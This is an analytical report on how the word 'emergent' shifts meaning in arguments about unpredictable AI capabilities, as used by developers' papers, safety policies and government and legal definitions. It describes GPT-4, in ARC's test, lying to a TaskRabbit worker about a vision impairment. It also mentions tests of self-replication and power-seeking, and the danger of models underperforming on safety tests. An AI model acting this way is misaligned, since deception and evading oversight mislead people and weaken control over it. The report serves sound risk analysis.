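# "Emergence" in arguments about unpredictable dangerous AI capabilities: sharp, unforeseen and untrained

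## What "emergent" means, and how an argument can change its meaning

In writing about AI, an emergent capability is roughly something that a large model can do and smaller models of the same kind cannot. Developers, researchers and governments have based warnings on this idea. If abilities can appear without notice as models grow, a dangerous one, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, could appear before anyone has prepared for it.

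People use "emergent" to mean several things. Some mean that a performance curve turns steeply upward. Others mean that nobody predicted the ability, or that nobody trained the model to have it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. An argument that starts with one meaning and ends with another may establish much less than it seems to.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

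A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Nobody writes in facts or skills by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting abilities as "discovered, not designed". Developers then add further stages, known as post-training, that reward the model for things like following instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most of these techniques as ways of harnessing what the prediction stage has already produced.

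*Loss* is the model's average error at prediction. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that really occurred, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some sources instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

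*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it at six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI trained a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call the formulas for such curves *scaling laws*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. So a developer can train a few small models, fit a curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

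That estimate doesn't include what the larger model will be able to do. To measure that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of sums that a model gets exactly right. Loss averages over every kind of text, so any single skill barely affects it. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, later illustrated this in *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024) by writing overall accuracy as a weighted sum of many separate skills, with grammar given a weight of one thousandth. If arithmetic has a similar weight, it can go from very poor to excellent while the total changes smoothly.

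OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show that the two measures can be only loosely related. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Yet the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which this loss does not measure.

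A reader can also tell little from the numbers alone about what a model can do. Yang Liang (2026), in a report for the Chinese site DoNews, lists the stages that Pachocki matched to them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for models that solve long-open problems in mathematics.

### The 2022 definition

In the best-known technical definition, from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". One of their examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score jumps well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models show the same pattern, with the jump at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion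 parameters).

Those two thresholds differ, so the jump in arithmetic does not happen at one fixed model size. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter Google model, PaLM, beat chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Du (2024) adds that LLaMA-13B, with less compute, could outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. "Larger" in the definition therefore has to mean larger within one family of models built and trained the same way.

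Read literally, the one-line definition also covers too much. CSET observes that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper plainly intends both. Professional basketball players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five, and they got them by steady practice. The surrounding text of the paper rules such cases out: performance has to stay near random up to a threshold and then climb. (Critics reply that the steepness often comes from all-or-nothing scoring, an objection that Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, restates and rejects.)

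An older meaning of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts. CSET notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues for holding AI research to a stricter version, in which researchers must find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without referring to billions of individual parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that a steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this stricter sense. The older meaning concerns how to explain a system, so it doesn't establish when an ability will appear or whether it will surprise anyone.

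### Five meanings to keep apart

Definitions in the research literature often combine several properties. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes abilities that depend on scale and appear "unpredictably and suddenly, whether the models are explicitly trained on them or not". This definition combines a sharp rise with a failure of prediction, and it applies with or without explicit training. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) more carefully lists the sharp rise and the inability to predict it as two separate features. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted four uses of the word, two of them opposites: a property that the model has without explicit training for it, and a property that the model learned from its training data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reasonably says that the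 term needs a more precise definition.

Five narrower terms do the work better.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Measured performance stays near chance over a range of scale and then rises steeply | A child topples off a bicycle for weeks, then one afternoon rides to the end of the street |
| Unforeseen | Nobody predicted it beforehand | A new café beside a stadium runs out of food on match day because nobody checked the fixture list |
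| Unforeseeable | No method available beforehand could have predicted it with useful accuracy | Next week's winning numbers in a fair lottery |
| Untargeted | The developer did not aim the training at this ability, whatever the data happened to teach | Parents hire a French babysitter simply to mind the child, and the child picks up French |
| Without training signal | Nothing in the training data or rewards taught the ability | A foal stands up within hours of birth, before anyone has shown it how or rewarded it |

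A capability is unforeseen if nobody predicted it, which can be checked by looking at who predicted what. Calling it unforeseeable is a much bigger claim, because it also covers every method that people could have used and didn't. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that thezvi quotes, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Even if that is exactly right, it shows only that the capabilities were unforeseen, and a well-designed set of small-scale tests might have done better.

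Wei and colleagues describe a smaller case of the same thing. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault and proposed a different design. PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without that redesign. The developers' diagnosis was wrong, but one wrong diagnosis is weak evidence that no better one was available.

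The last two rows of the table differ in a similar way. ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking chess moves, though often illegal ones. Rogers and Luccioni don't find this surprising, even if nobody at OpenAI set out to teach it chess, because the web is full of chess transcripts. If nobody did, chess was an untargeted ability with plenty of training signal. To show that an ability had no training signal, a researcher would need to establish that nothing in the data could have taught it, which no outsider can do for a commercial model with secret data.

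Sharpness is independent of all this. During a total solar eclipse daylight collapses within minutes, and astronomers publish the time years ahead.

### How the argument goes wrong

*Equivocation* is an error in which a word changes meaning between the steps of an argument, so the conclusion does not follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the error is easy to miss because the repeated word hides the break in the reasoning.

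*Clarifying Arguments*, a logic textbook from the University of Minnesota Libraries, gives an example of how a word can change meaning within an argument. A university boasted that its libraries had grown by 25 percent in four years, from 4,000,000 volumes to 5,000,000. The arithmetic is correct, but someone overheard a library worker say that the staff had begun to count free government publications. If so, "volumes" covered more in the second figure than in the first, and the growth rate does not follow.

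The boast might still be true. If the library owned only a few hundred government publications, the change in counting would hardly matter and the 25 percent would stand. The claim that it owned so few is a *bridging premise*, an extra claim that makes the step from one meaning to the other valid. A bridging premise needs its own evidence, so somebody has to count the government publications.

Here is the suspect argument about AI, in its barest form:

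1. Some capabilities of language models rise sharply with scale.
2. So those capabilities are emergent.
3. Emergent capabilities cannot be foreseen. **[First shift: from sharp to unforeseeable]**
4. Emergent capabilities are not trained for. **[Second shift: from sharp to untargeted, or to without training signal]**
5. So neither forecasting nor control of training will protect us.

The textbook's remedy is to replace the ambiguous word with a clear one and check whether the argument still works. In step 2, "emergent" can only mean "sharp", because step 1 establishes only sharpness. If "emergent" means "unforeseeable" in step 3, that step is true by definition, but nothing connects it to the sharp capabilities of step 2. If it means "sharp", the logic holds, and step 3 becomes the claim that nobody could have predicted any capability that rises sharply. This is the first bridging premise,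 a factual claim that could be false.

Wei and colleagues supply part of this connection. They say that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". For the benchmark score itself, this is nearly true by definition, because extrapolating from flat scores predicts more flat scores. But it rules out only one method of prediction, and the argument needs all the others to fail as well.

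Step 4 has the same gap. A steep curve doesn't show what was in the training data. Web text contains many worked sums, so a model's sudden success at three-digit addition is poor evidence that it had nothing to learn from. The second bridging premise would have to be that nothing in the data or rewards taught the capabilities that rise sharply.

Switching to the weaker reading, "untargeted", makes step 4 easier to defend but doesn't establish step 5. Parents who don't want their child to pick up French from a babysitter can hire a different one. Similarly, a developer who learns that certain documents teach an unwanted skill can remove them, even though nobody meant to teach it. Reaching the conclusion from "untargeted" requires the further premise that developers cannot find the relevant material or cannot remove it in time.

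Popular accounts sometimes shift between meanings in a single sentence. CSET quotes a voiceover from the American television programme *60 Minutes* about AI systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". This describes the skills as both unexpected and self-taught, but CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included self-teaching.

Step 5 could still be true. Someone might find good evidence for both bridging premises, or might argue directly that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, without appealing to steep curves. That direct argument doesn't need the word "emergent" and should be judged without it. A smaller problem is that step 1 covers only "some" capabilities, so nothing follows about protection unless the dangerous ones are among them.

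Using a word loosely is a fallacy only if a conclusion depends on it. According to the Minnesota textbook, a word with several meanings causes no trouble when context makes clear which one the writer means. The paper by Wei and colleagues is a fair test because it uses all three popular senses. Besides describing steep curves and the failure of extrapolation, they call emergent tasks unpredictable "in the sense that these tasks are not explicitly included in pre-training". That is an odd meaning for "unpredictable", but they make the change of sense explicit. They also say that risks such as bias and toxicity deserve attention whether or not they fit the definition of emergence, so their case for concern doesn't depend on the word.

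## How AI developers and researchers have used "emergent" and "surprise" when describing risk

A large group led from Stanford connected emergence with risk in 2021, and Anthropic researchers did so in early 2022, both before Wei and colleagues. OpenAI followed in 2023, when it released GPT-4. They did not all mean the same thing by "emergence". In their safety policies, the big developers have since described risk in terms of thresholds and tests instead.

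### Stanford, 2021: behaviour that nobody wrote in

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

By that definition, an ordinary spam filter has emergent behaviour. Its developer trains it to catch spam using labelled examples, but an algorithm works out from those examples which words should count against a message. Bommasani and colleagues accept this. In their history of the field, methods for doing a task emerged first, with the machine learning of the 1990s, and whole abilities emerged only with foundation models. So the definition covers skills whether or not developers aimed for them, and it doesn't require sharp improvement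 or a failed forecast.

Bommasani and colleagues' main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a prompt alone, without further training. It is called few-shot learning if the prompt includes a few worked examples. They describe this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", which makes it both untargeted and unforeseen. They state these two extra claims explicitly instead of leaving them to the word "emergent".

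Their evidence that nobody anticipated it is weak. They compare GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, but this doesn't show what people expected. OpenAI had titled its 2019 paper on GPT-2 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, so the general idea that a text predictor might pick up many tasks was already in print. The comparison also can't show whether the ability rose steeply or gradually, because the two models differ more than a hundredfold in size.

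"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" argues that relying heavily on a few models is risky because emergence "generates substantial uncertainty over the capabilities and flaws" of these models. At the time, developers were adapting almost all leading language systems from a few models such as Google's BERT, so a flaw in one model would pass to everything built on it.

The step from "nobody constructed it" to "nobody is sure what it can do" is a fairly good bridging premise. An engineer who wrote every rule of a program can look up what it does in a given case, whereas the owner of a trained model has to test it. This uncertainty is about models that already exist, so Bommasani and colleagues don't need to claim that future abilities are unforeseeable, and their conclusion doesn't depend on a change in the meaning of "emergent".

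### Anthropic, 2022: predictable loss and surprising abilities

Surprise is central to the argument of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Loss falls predictably as developers spend more on training, which makes large models an attractive investment. But "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time", so developers struggle to anticipate what will happen when they release a model.

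They divide this thesis into four features of large models: smooth improvement in general, abrupt gains on specific tasks, open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. For the abrupt gains they use three examples from earlier papers:

- **Arithmetic.** GPT-3 shows the jump already described. On three-digit addition alone, accuracy is under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.
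- **Exam questions.** On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters stay below 30%. The full model, with 280 billion, reaches 60%.
- **Programming.** The share of programs written by a Google model that solve a set problem rises from 6% to 13% as the model grows from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

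The first example is the most convincing. The MMLU figures skip from under 6 billion parameters to 280 billion, so they fit gradual improvement as well as a sudden jump. In the programming example, the larger model still fails on 87% of its attempts.

Ganguli and colleagues write that performance on a task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly". Even if all three jumps are sharp, the graphs are evidence only for "abruptly". To support "unpredictably", they would need to show that someone made a serious forecast and got it wrong, and they report no such attempt. They explain the jumps by saying that any single skill barely affects the average loss, and compare them to daily weather, which varies more than a seasonal average. But meteorologists do forecast tomorrow's weather, using information other than the seasonal average.

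This is the first shift described earlier, from sharp to unforeseeable, and the strong form of the thesis depends on it. Their conclusion about safety is more careful. They write that harmful abilities "may emerge at scale" and "may be difficult to anticipate", which is reasonable as a statement of what could happen.

They also concede that some specific abilities are predictable. In discussing why companies build these models, they mention developers who target "a specific model capability which is accompanied by a scaling law". It would therefore be useful to know which abilities follow scaling laws.

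Their own experiment uses "emergence" in another way. They gave language models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. They don't think anyone should use a language model for this, and they chose the task because its potential for harm is obvious. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

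Ganguli and colleagues say that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other contexts. But they report that the models became "increasingly accurate" with size and that the racial disparity grew "smoothly". The case is surprising because nobody built the models for this purpose, and the ability stayed hidden until somebody tried it. In this report's terms, the ability was untargeted and perhaps unforeseen, but they give little reason to call it sharp. They found that toxic language also increases smoothly with model size, and their examples of abrupt emergence are harmless skills rather than the harms they measured.

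The better argument for caution is that models accept open-ended inputs. A developer can't try every input before release, so some abilities will go unnoticed, even if performance improves smoothly with scale. For example, the video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything. This didn't require a larger model. Ganguli and colleagues discuss this source of surprise under its own heading, with its own evidence, and here they keep the different meanings separate.

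### OpenAI, 2023: from new capabilities to goals absent from training

OpenAI published a system card, a document about a model's risks and safeguards, with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its section "Potential for Risky Emergent Behaviors" opens with the sentence "Novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models", for which OpenAI cites Ganguli and colleagues and Wei and colleagues. Those papers support the sentence with evidence from sums, exam questions and similar benchmarks.

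In the next sentence, OpenAI lists three especially worrying capabilities: making and acting on long-term plans, gaining power and resources, and behaving in an increasingly "agentic" way. It now cites different sources, with a paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann on the alignment problem for planning, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for power-seeking, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, for "agentic". None of the three abrupt examples from Ganguli and colleagues involves planning or power, so the evidence for the first sentence doesn't support the second.

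OpenAI then explains that an agentic system can, among other things, accomplish goals that "have not appeared in training". This definition covers both an innocent case and an alarming one. If someone asks GPT-4 to plan a birthday party for a beekeeper, that exact goal has probably never appeared in training, but handling it is ordinary generalisation from plenty of relevant text. In the alarming case, the model pursues goals that neither its training nor its user gave it.

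"Some evidence already exists of such emergent behavior in models", OpenAI continues, citing Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, and Chan's paper again. In the opening sentence, "emergent" covered any new ability of a more powerful model, but here it covers agentic behaviour, including the pursuit of goals absent from training. Research on benchmark jumps had not shown that models acquire goals of their own, though a reader could easily conclude that it had.

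OpenAI concludes that power-seeking is worth testing for, and this conclusion has separate support. OpenAI cites Steve Omohundro, Bostrom, and mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues for the argument that money, access and continued operation are useful for most objectives, so the best plans tend to include getting them. This argument has its own weakness, because a trained model may not do what an ideal plan would include. But it doesn't rely on steep curves or on the word "emergent", so the change in the word's meaning doesn't undermine the call for tests.

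OpenAI appears to cite the wrong paper for its claim that existing models can identify power-seeking as a useful strategy. The reference number leads to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which is about using one model to provoke bad replies from another. OpenAI may have meant *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which has the same first author, Ethan Perez, and appears elsewhere in the reference list.

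The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-4 by connecting them to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this system could make money, copy itself to new servers and make itself harder to stop, and found it ineffective. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

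The lie is worth worrying about, but the episode is evidence about what GPT-4 could do in pursuit of a goal that ARC had given it. It doesn't show a goal arising without training. OpenAI also warned that the results were preliminary, because ARC had not tested the final version and could not fine-tune the model.

OpenAI separates the meanings better at the end of the system card than in the section on emergent behaviours. It recommends tests for particular capabilities that would be dangerous "if they emerged in future models", and wants the methods to be "open-ended enough to detect unforeseen risks". Somebody has to think of a capability before designing a test for it, so "emerged" here doesn't mean "unforeseen". OpenAI lists jumps from fine-tuning and prompting as a further problem, since these can happen without the model getting larger. The main part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes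 predicting some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models.

### The companies' current policies

The same list of recommendations includes the rule that "above a safety critical threshold, assurance of sufficient safety is required". In 2023, while Markus Anderljung and colleagues were arguing that unexpected capabilities justified regulation, companies began turning such rules into policies. METR introduced the idea that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic adopted its first such policy in September.

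A threshold describes something a model can do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for help to "novice" actors. A model would cross the line whether it gained the ability overnight or improved slowly on a chemistry course that its developer had assembled. The policies therefore don't depend on any of the disputed meanings of "emergent".

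Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins similarly, with severe risks that may arise from "high-impact capabilities". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, the company organises its policy around Critical Capability Levels and added a set of tracked levels in April 2026. The company's web page describes protocols to detect when models reach such levels at any point in their life cycle.

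Related words are still used, mostly with everyday meanings. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write of "staying ahead of emerging risks". "Emerging" here means new, and staying ahead of such risks requires foreseeing at least some of them. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on "capabilities that may emerge in real world use and misuse". These capabilities emerge when users uncover them with better prompts and tools, and the model itself may be unchanged.

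OpenAI also relies on forecasting. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) aimed to "track, evaluate, forecast" catastrophic risks. Under the current version, which the company still called its foundation in May 2026, work on safeguards starts once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold. This makes sense only if at least some specific capabilities can be predicted. OpenAI also allows for forecasts that fail, since the framework covers minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In this report's terms, OpenAI treats those increases as unforeseen but doesn't call them unforeseeable.

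Anthropic is more doubtful about forecasts than OpenAI. In October 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method because, it said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It asked instead for informal estimates of the effect of further scaling. This claim about the precision of forecasts is much weaker than the 2022 claim that specific capabilities can't be predicted.

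Often the uncertainty concerns a model that already exists. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", referring to its highest threshold for hacking ability. After further benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the September release that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI was unsure how to measure the ability, but had described it in writing more than a year earlier.

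Anthropic also provides the clearest contrast with the GPT-4 system card. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers argue either that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently trained" the models with dangerous goals or that catastrophic harm is unlikely for other reasons. This wording covers goals that the developer never intended but still treats training as their cause. OpenAI's phrase about goals that "have not appeared in training" blurred the difference between goals that are unintended and goals that don't come from training.

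| Text | Meaning in play | Inference | Does it need a change of meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Behaviour that training induced and nobody wrote; in-context learning is also untargeted and unforeseen | Relying on a few poorly understood models is risky | No |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Sharp for benchmarks; untargeted for new uses | Developers will struggle to anticipate the effects of release | Only for the claim that specific abilities "can't be predicted" |
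| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, system card | New in more powerful models, then goals absent from training | Developers should test for power-seeking | No, though the wording invites one |
| Anthropic's policy | Thresholds; dangerous goals from deliberate or accidental training | Developers should make a strong argument for safety at each threshold | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Thresholds; abilities that come to light in use | Test results are a lower bound | No |
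| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability levels; "emerging" risks are new ones | Developers should detect dangerous levels and prepare for them | No |

Thresholds, though, only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and can build tests that measure the ability. OpenAI also has research categories for dangers it can't yet measure well, such as a model underperforming on purpose during safety tests, but people have already identified these dangers too. OpenAI reviews its list periodically and when it learns significant new information. To find dangers that nobody has imagined, it still needs the open-ended testing it recommended in 2023.

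## How governments define frontier AI and describe its unpredictability

Governments mostly define advanced AI by comparing a model with the best existing ones or by the compute used to train it. None of the main legal definitions in Europe or the United States requires a capability to be sharp, unforeseeable or untrained. Those ideas appear in discussion papers and preambles, where imprecise wording creates no legal duties, and in explainers written for legislators.

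### From the UK papers to the International AI Safety Report

The UK government wrote the discussion paper *Frontier AI* to prepare for the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper borrowed the term "frontier AI" from an academic proposal for regulation and defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

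This definition is a ranking, so the best models of any year qualify, even if they improved in small steps that everybody expected. The word "today's" has also become ambiguous. If it still means 2023, many cheap models now count as frontier AI, but if it means the present day, GPT-4 no longer counts, even though it is no safer than it was.

The paper discusses unpredictability separately from the definition, and at first does so carefully. The government writes that average performance across many tasks improves fairly predictably with scale, but that developers have often failed to anticipate particular capabilities. It then mentions sudden jumps, citing Wei and colleagues, and adds that their interpretation is contested, citing *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. "In any case", it concludes, "we cannot currently reliably predict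 ahead of time" which specific capabilities a larger model will gain. The paper therefore doesn't infer that capabilities are unforeseeable from the claim that they appear suddenly.

The paper's closing section is less careful, omitting "currently" and "reliably": "We cannot predict which specific capabilities will emerge as AI improves." This makes a remark about the state of forecasting in 2023 read like a permanent limit.

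The evidence for surprise is also thin. The government gives no source for its statement that many capabilities were not anticipated before training. It cites *The Reversal Curse* for a related claim, that people often find surprising capabilities that testing missed. But *The Reversal Curse* shows that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which is a surprising weakness, not a capability. Still, the government asks only for more research into AI risk in the discussion paper, and the careful version of the claim justifies that.

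The government handles loss of control better than OpenAI did in the GPT-4 system card. It says an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed, and it discusses the evidence for each separately.

The UK government annex *Future risks of frontier AI* mixes two meanings in its definition of "emergent". It counts a skill as emergent if the model "was not explicitly designed to do" it and smaller models lack it, and gives arithmetic as the example. The first condition, like Bommasani and colleagues' definition, excludes almost nothing. The annex also reports objections from experts, some of whom think that supposedly emergent skills come from following instructions and matching patterns in the training data. If they are right, the models received plenty of training signal for these skills.

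The government concedes that emergence is contested, but says detailed predictions will be difficult for as long as many experts interpret new capabilities as emergent. This inference is odd, because the capabilities would be just as hard to predict if experts interpreted them differently.

A few paragraphs earlier, the annex makes the better argument that developers may know more than outsiders about what their next models will do, while governments lack good tests, agreed measures of progress and information about training data. So a capability can surprise the UK government even when the company building the model fully expects it. Requiring companies to share what they know might fix this problem, which better forecasting science would not solve.

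At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration repeats the ranking definition and adds some narrow AI systems that could cause harm. The signatories say that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

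The declaration's "therefore" depends on the premise that people can't easily predict what they don't understand. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but scaling laws are an exception, since developers use them to forecast a model's loss quite well without understanding how the model works inside. The conclusion that capabilities are "hard to predict" is at least modest. The declaration also refers to "unforeseen risks" from AI's capability to manipulate content, but there the capability is already known and the surprise would be its consequences. None of this wording has legal effect, because the signatories committed to cooperation and research and set no test that a model must pass.

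The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, from February 2026, describes new capabilities as often difficult to predict, even for developers. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results don't reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in real use. This gap makes it hard to judge existing models as well as forecast future ones. Both problems could exist even if capabilities didn't arrive suddenly, and "often difficult" to predict doesn't mean impossible to predict.

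### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's definitions carry legal consequences. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is nearly the same as the British ranking, but the word "recorded" ties the comparison to capabilities that somebody has already observed.

The same article defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the customers they serve. The impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, so the definition relies, if anything, on harm being foreseeable.

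Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the definition "largely ignores the unpredictable and cascading nature of risks" in interconnected systems. Their criticism is unfair about cascades, because they quote the definition without its closing words, which are about risks that spread. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

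Their case on unpredictability is better, but narrower than they suggest. The words "reasonably foreseeable" apply to the harmful effects, so nobody has to foresee when a capability will arrive or which model will have it first. A regulator can foresee that a model with strong hacking skills might shut down hospitals without knowing whether such a model is one year away or five. The wording can miss a kind of harm that has not yet happened and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, unless the model's reach alone brings it within the definition.

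Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. None of these criteria depends on whether the model improved gradually or suddenly.

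Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that people may understand the "full range of capabilities in a model" better once it is on the market. It also says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The drafters therefore doubted that testing before release would find every capability, but trusted prediction enough to base a legal presumption on it. The two positions are compatible because overall performance is easier to predict than any single skill.

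The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) the details of compliance. In their *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary way to meet the Act's obligations. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which at the time included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

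The chapter's preamble says only that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". Under its measures, developers who sign up to the Code estimate when they expect to reach the next tier of risk and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Together, these measures imply that forecasting will sometimes work and sometimes miss surprises. The Code uses "emergent" to describe what testers should look for and attaches no consequences to calling a property emergent.

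These definitions are still in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July, left both of them and Article 51 unchanged. It added a ban on selling AI systems whose intended purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if a system lacks adequate safeguards and its training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that it never aimed for the ability.

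### American definitions

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI classified models by their dangerous capabilities, whereas the British and European definitions ranked them against other models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Even the world's most advanced model could fall outside this definition if it performed poorly at dangerous tasks.

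The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to abilities that a model doesn't yet show. But officials applying it must judge in advance what a modest amount of further training would bring out, which presupposes that somebody can foresee this. The definition also applies whether the ability was a target of training or a by-product. It no longer has force because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

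California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by training compute. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. As in Europe, the legal test includes whether the risk is foreseeable. In its findings, the legislature expresses concern that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities, citing malicious use and malfunction.

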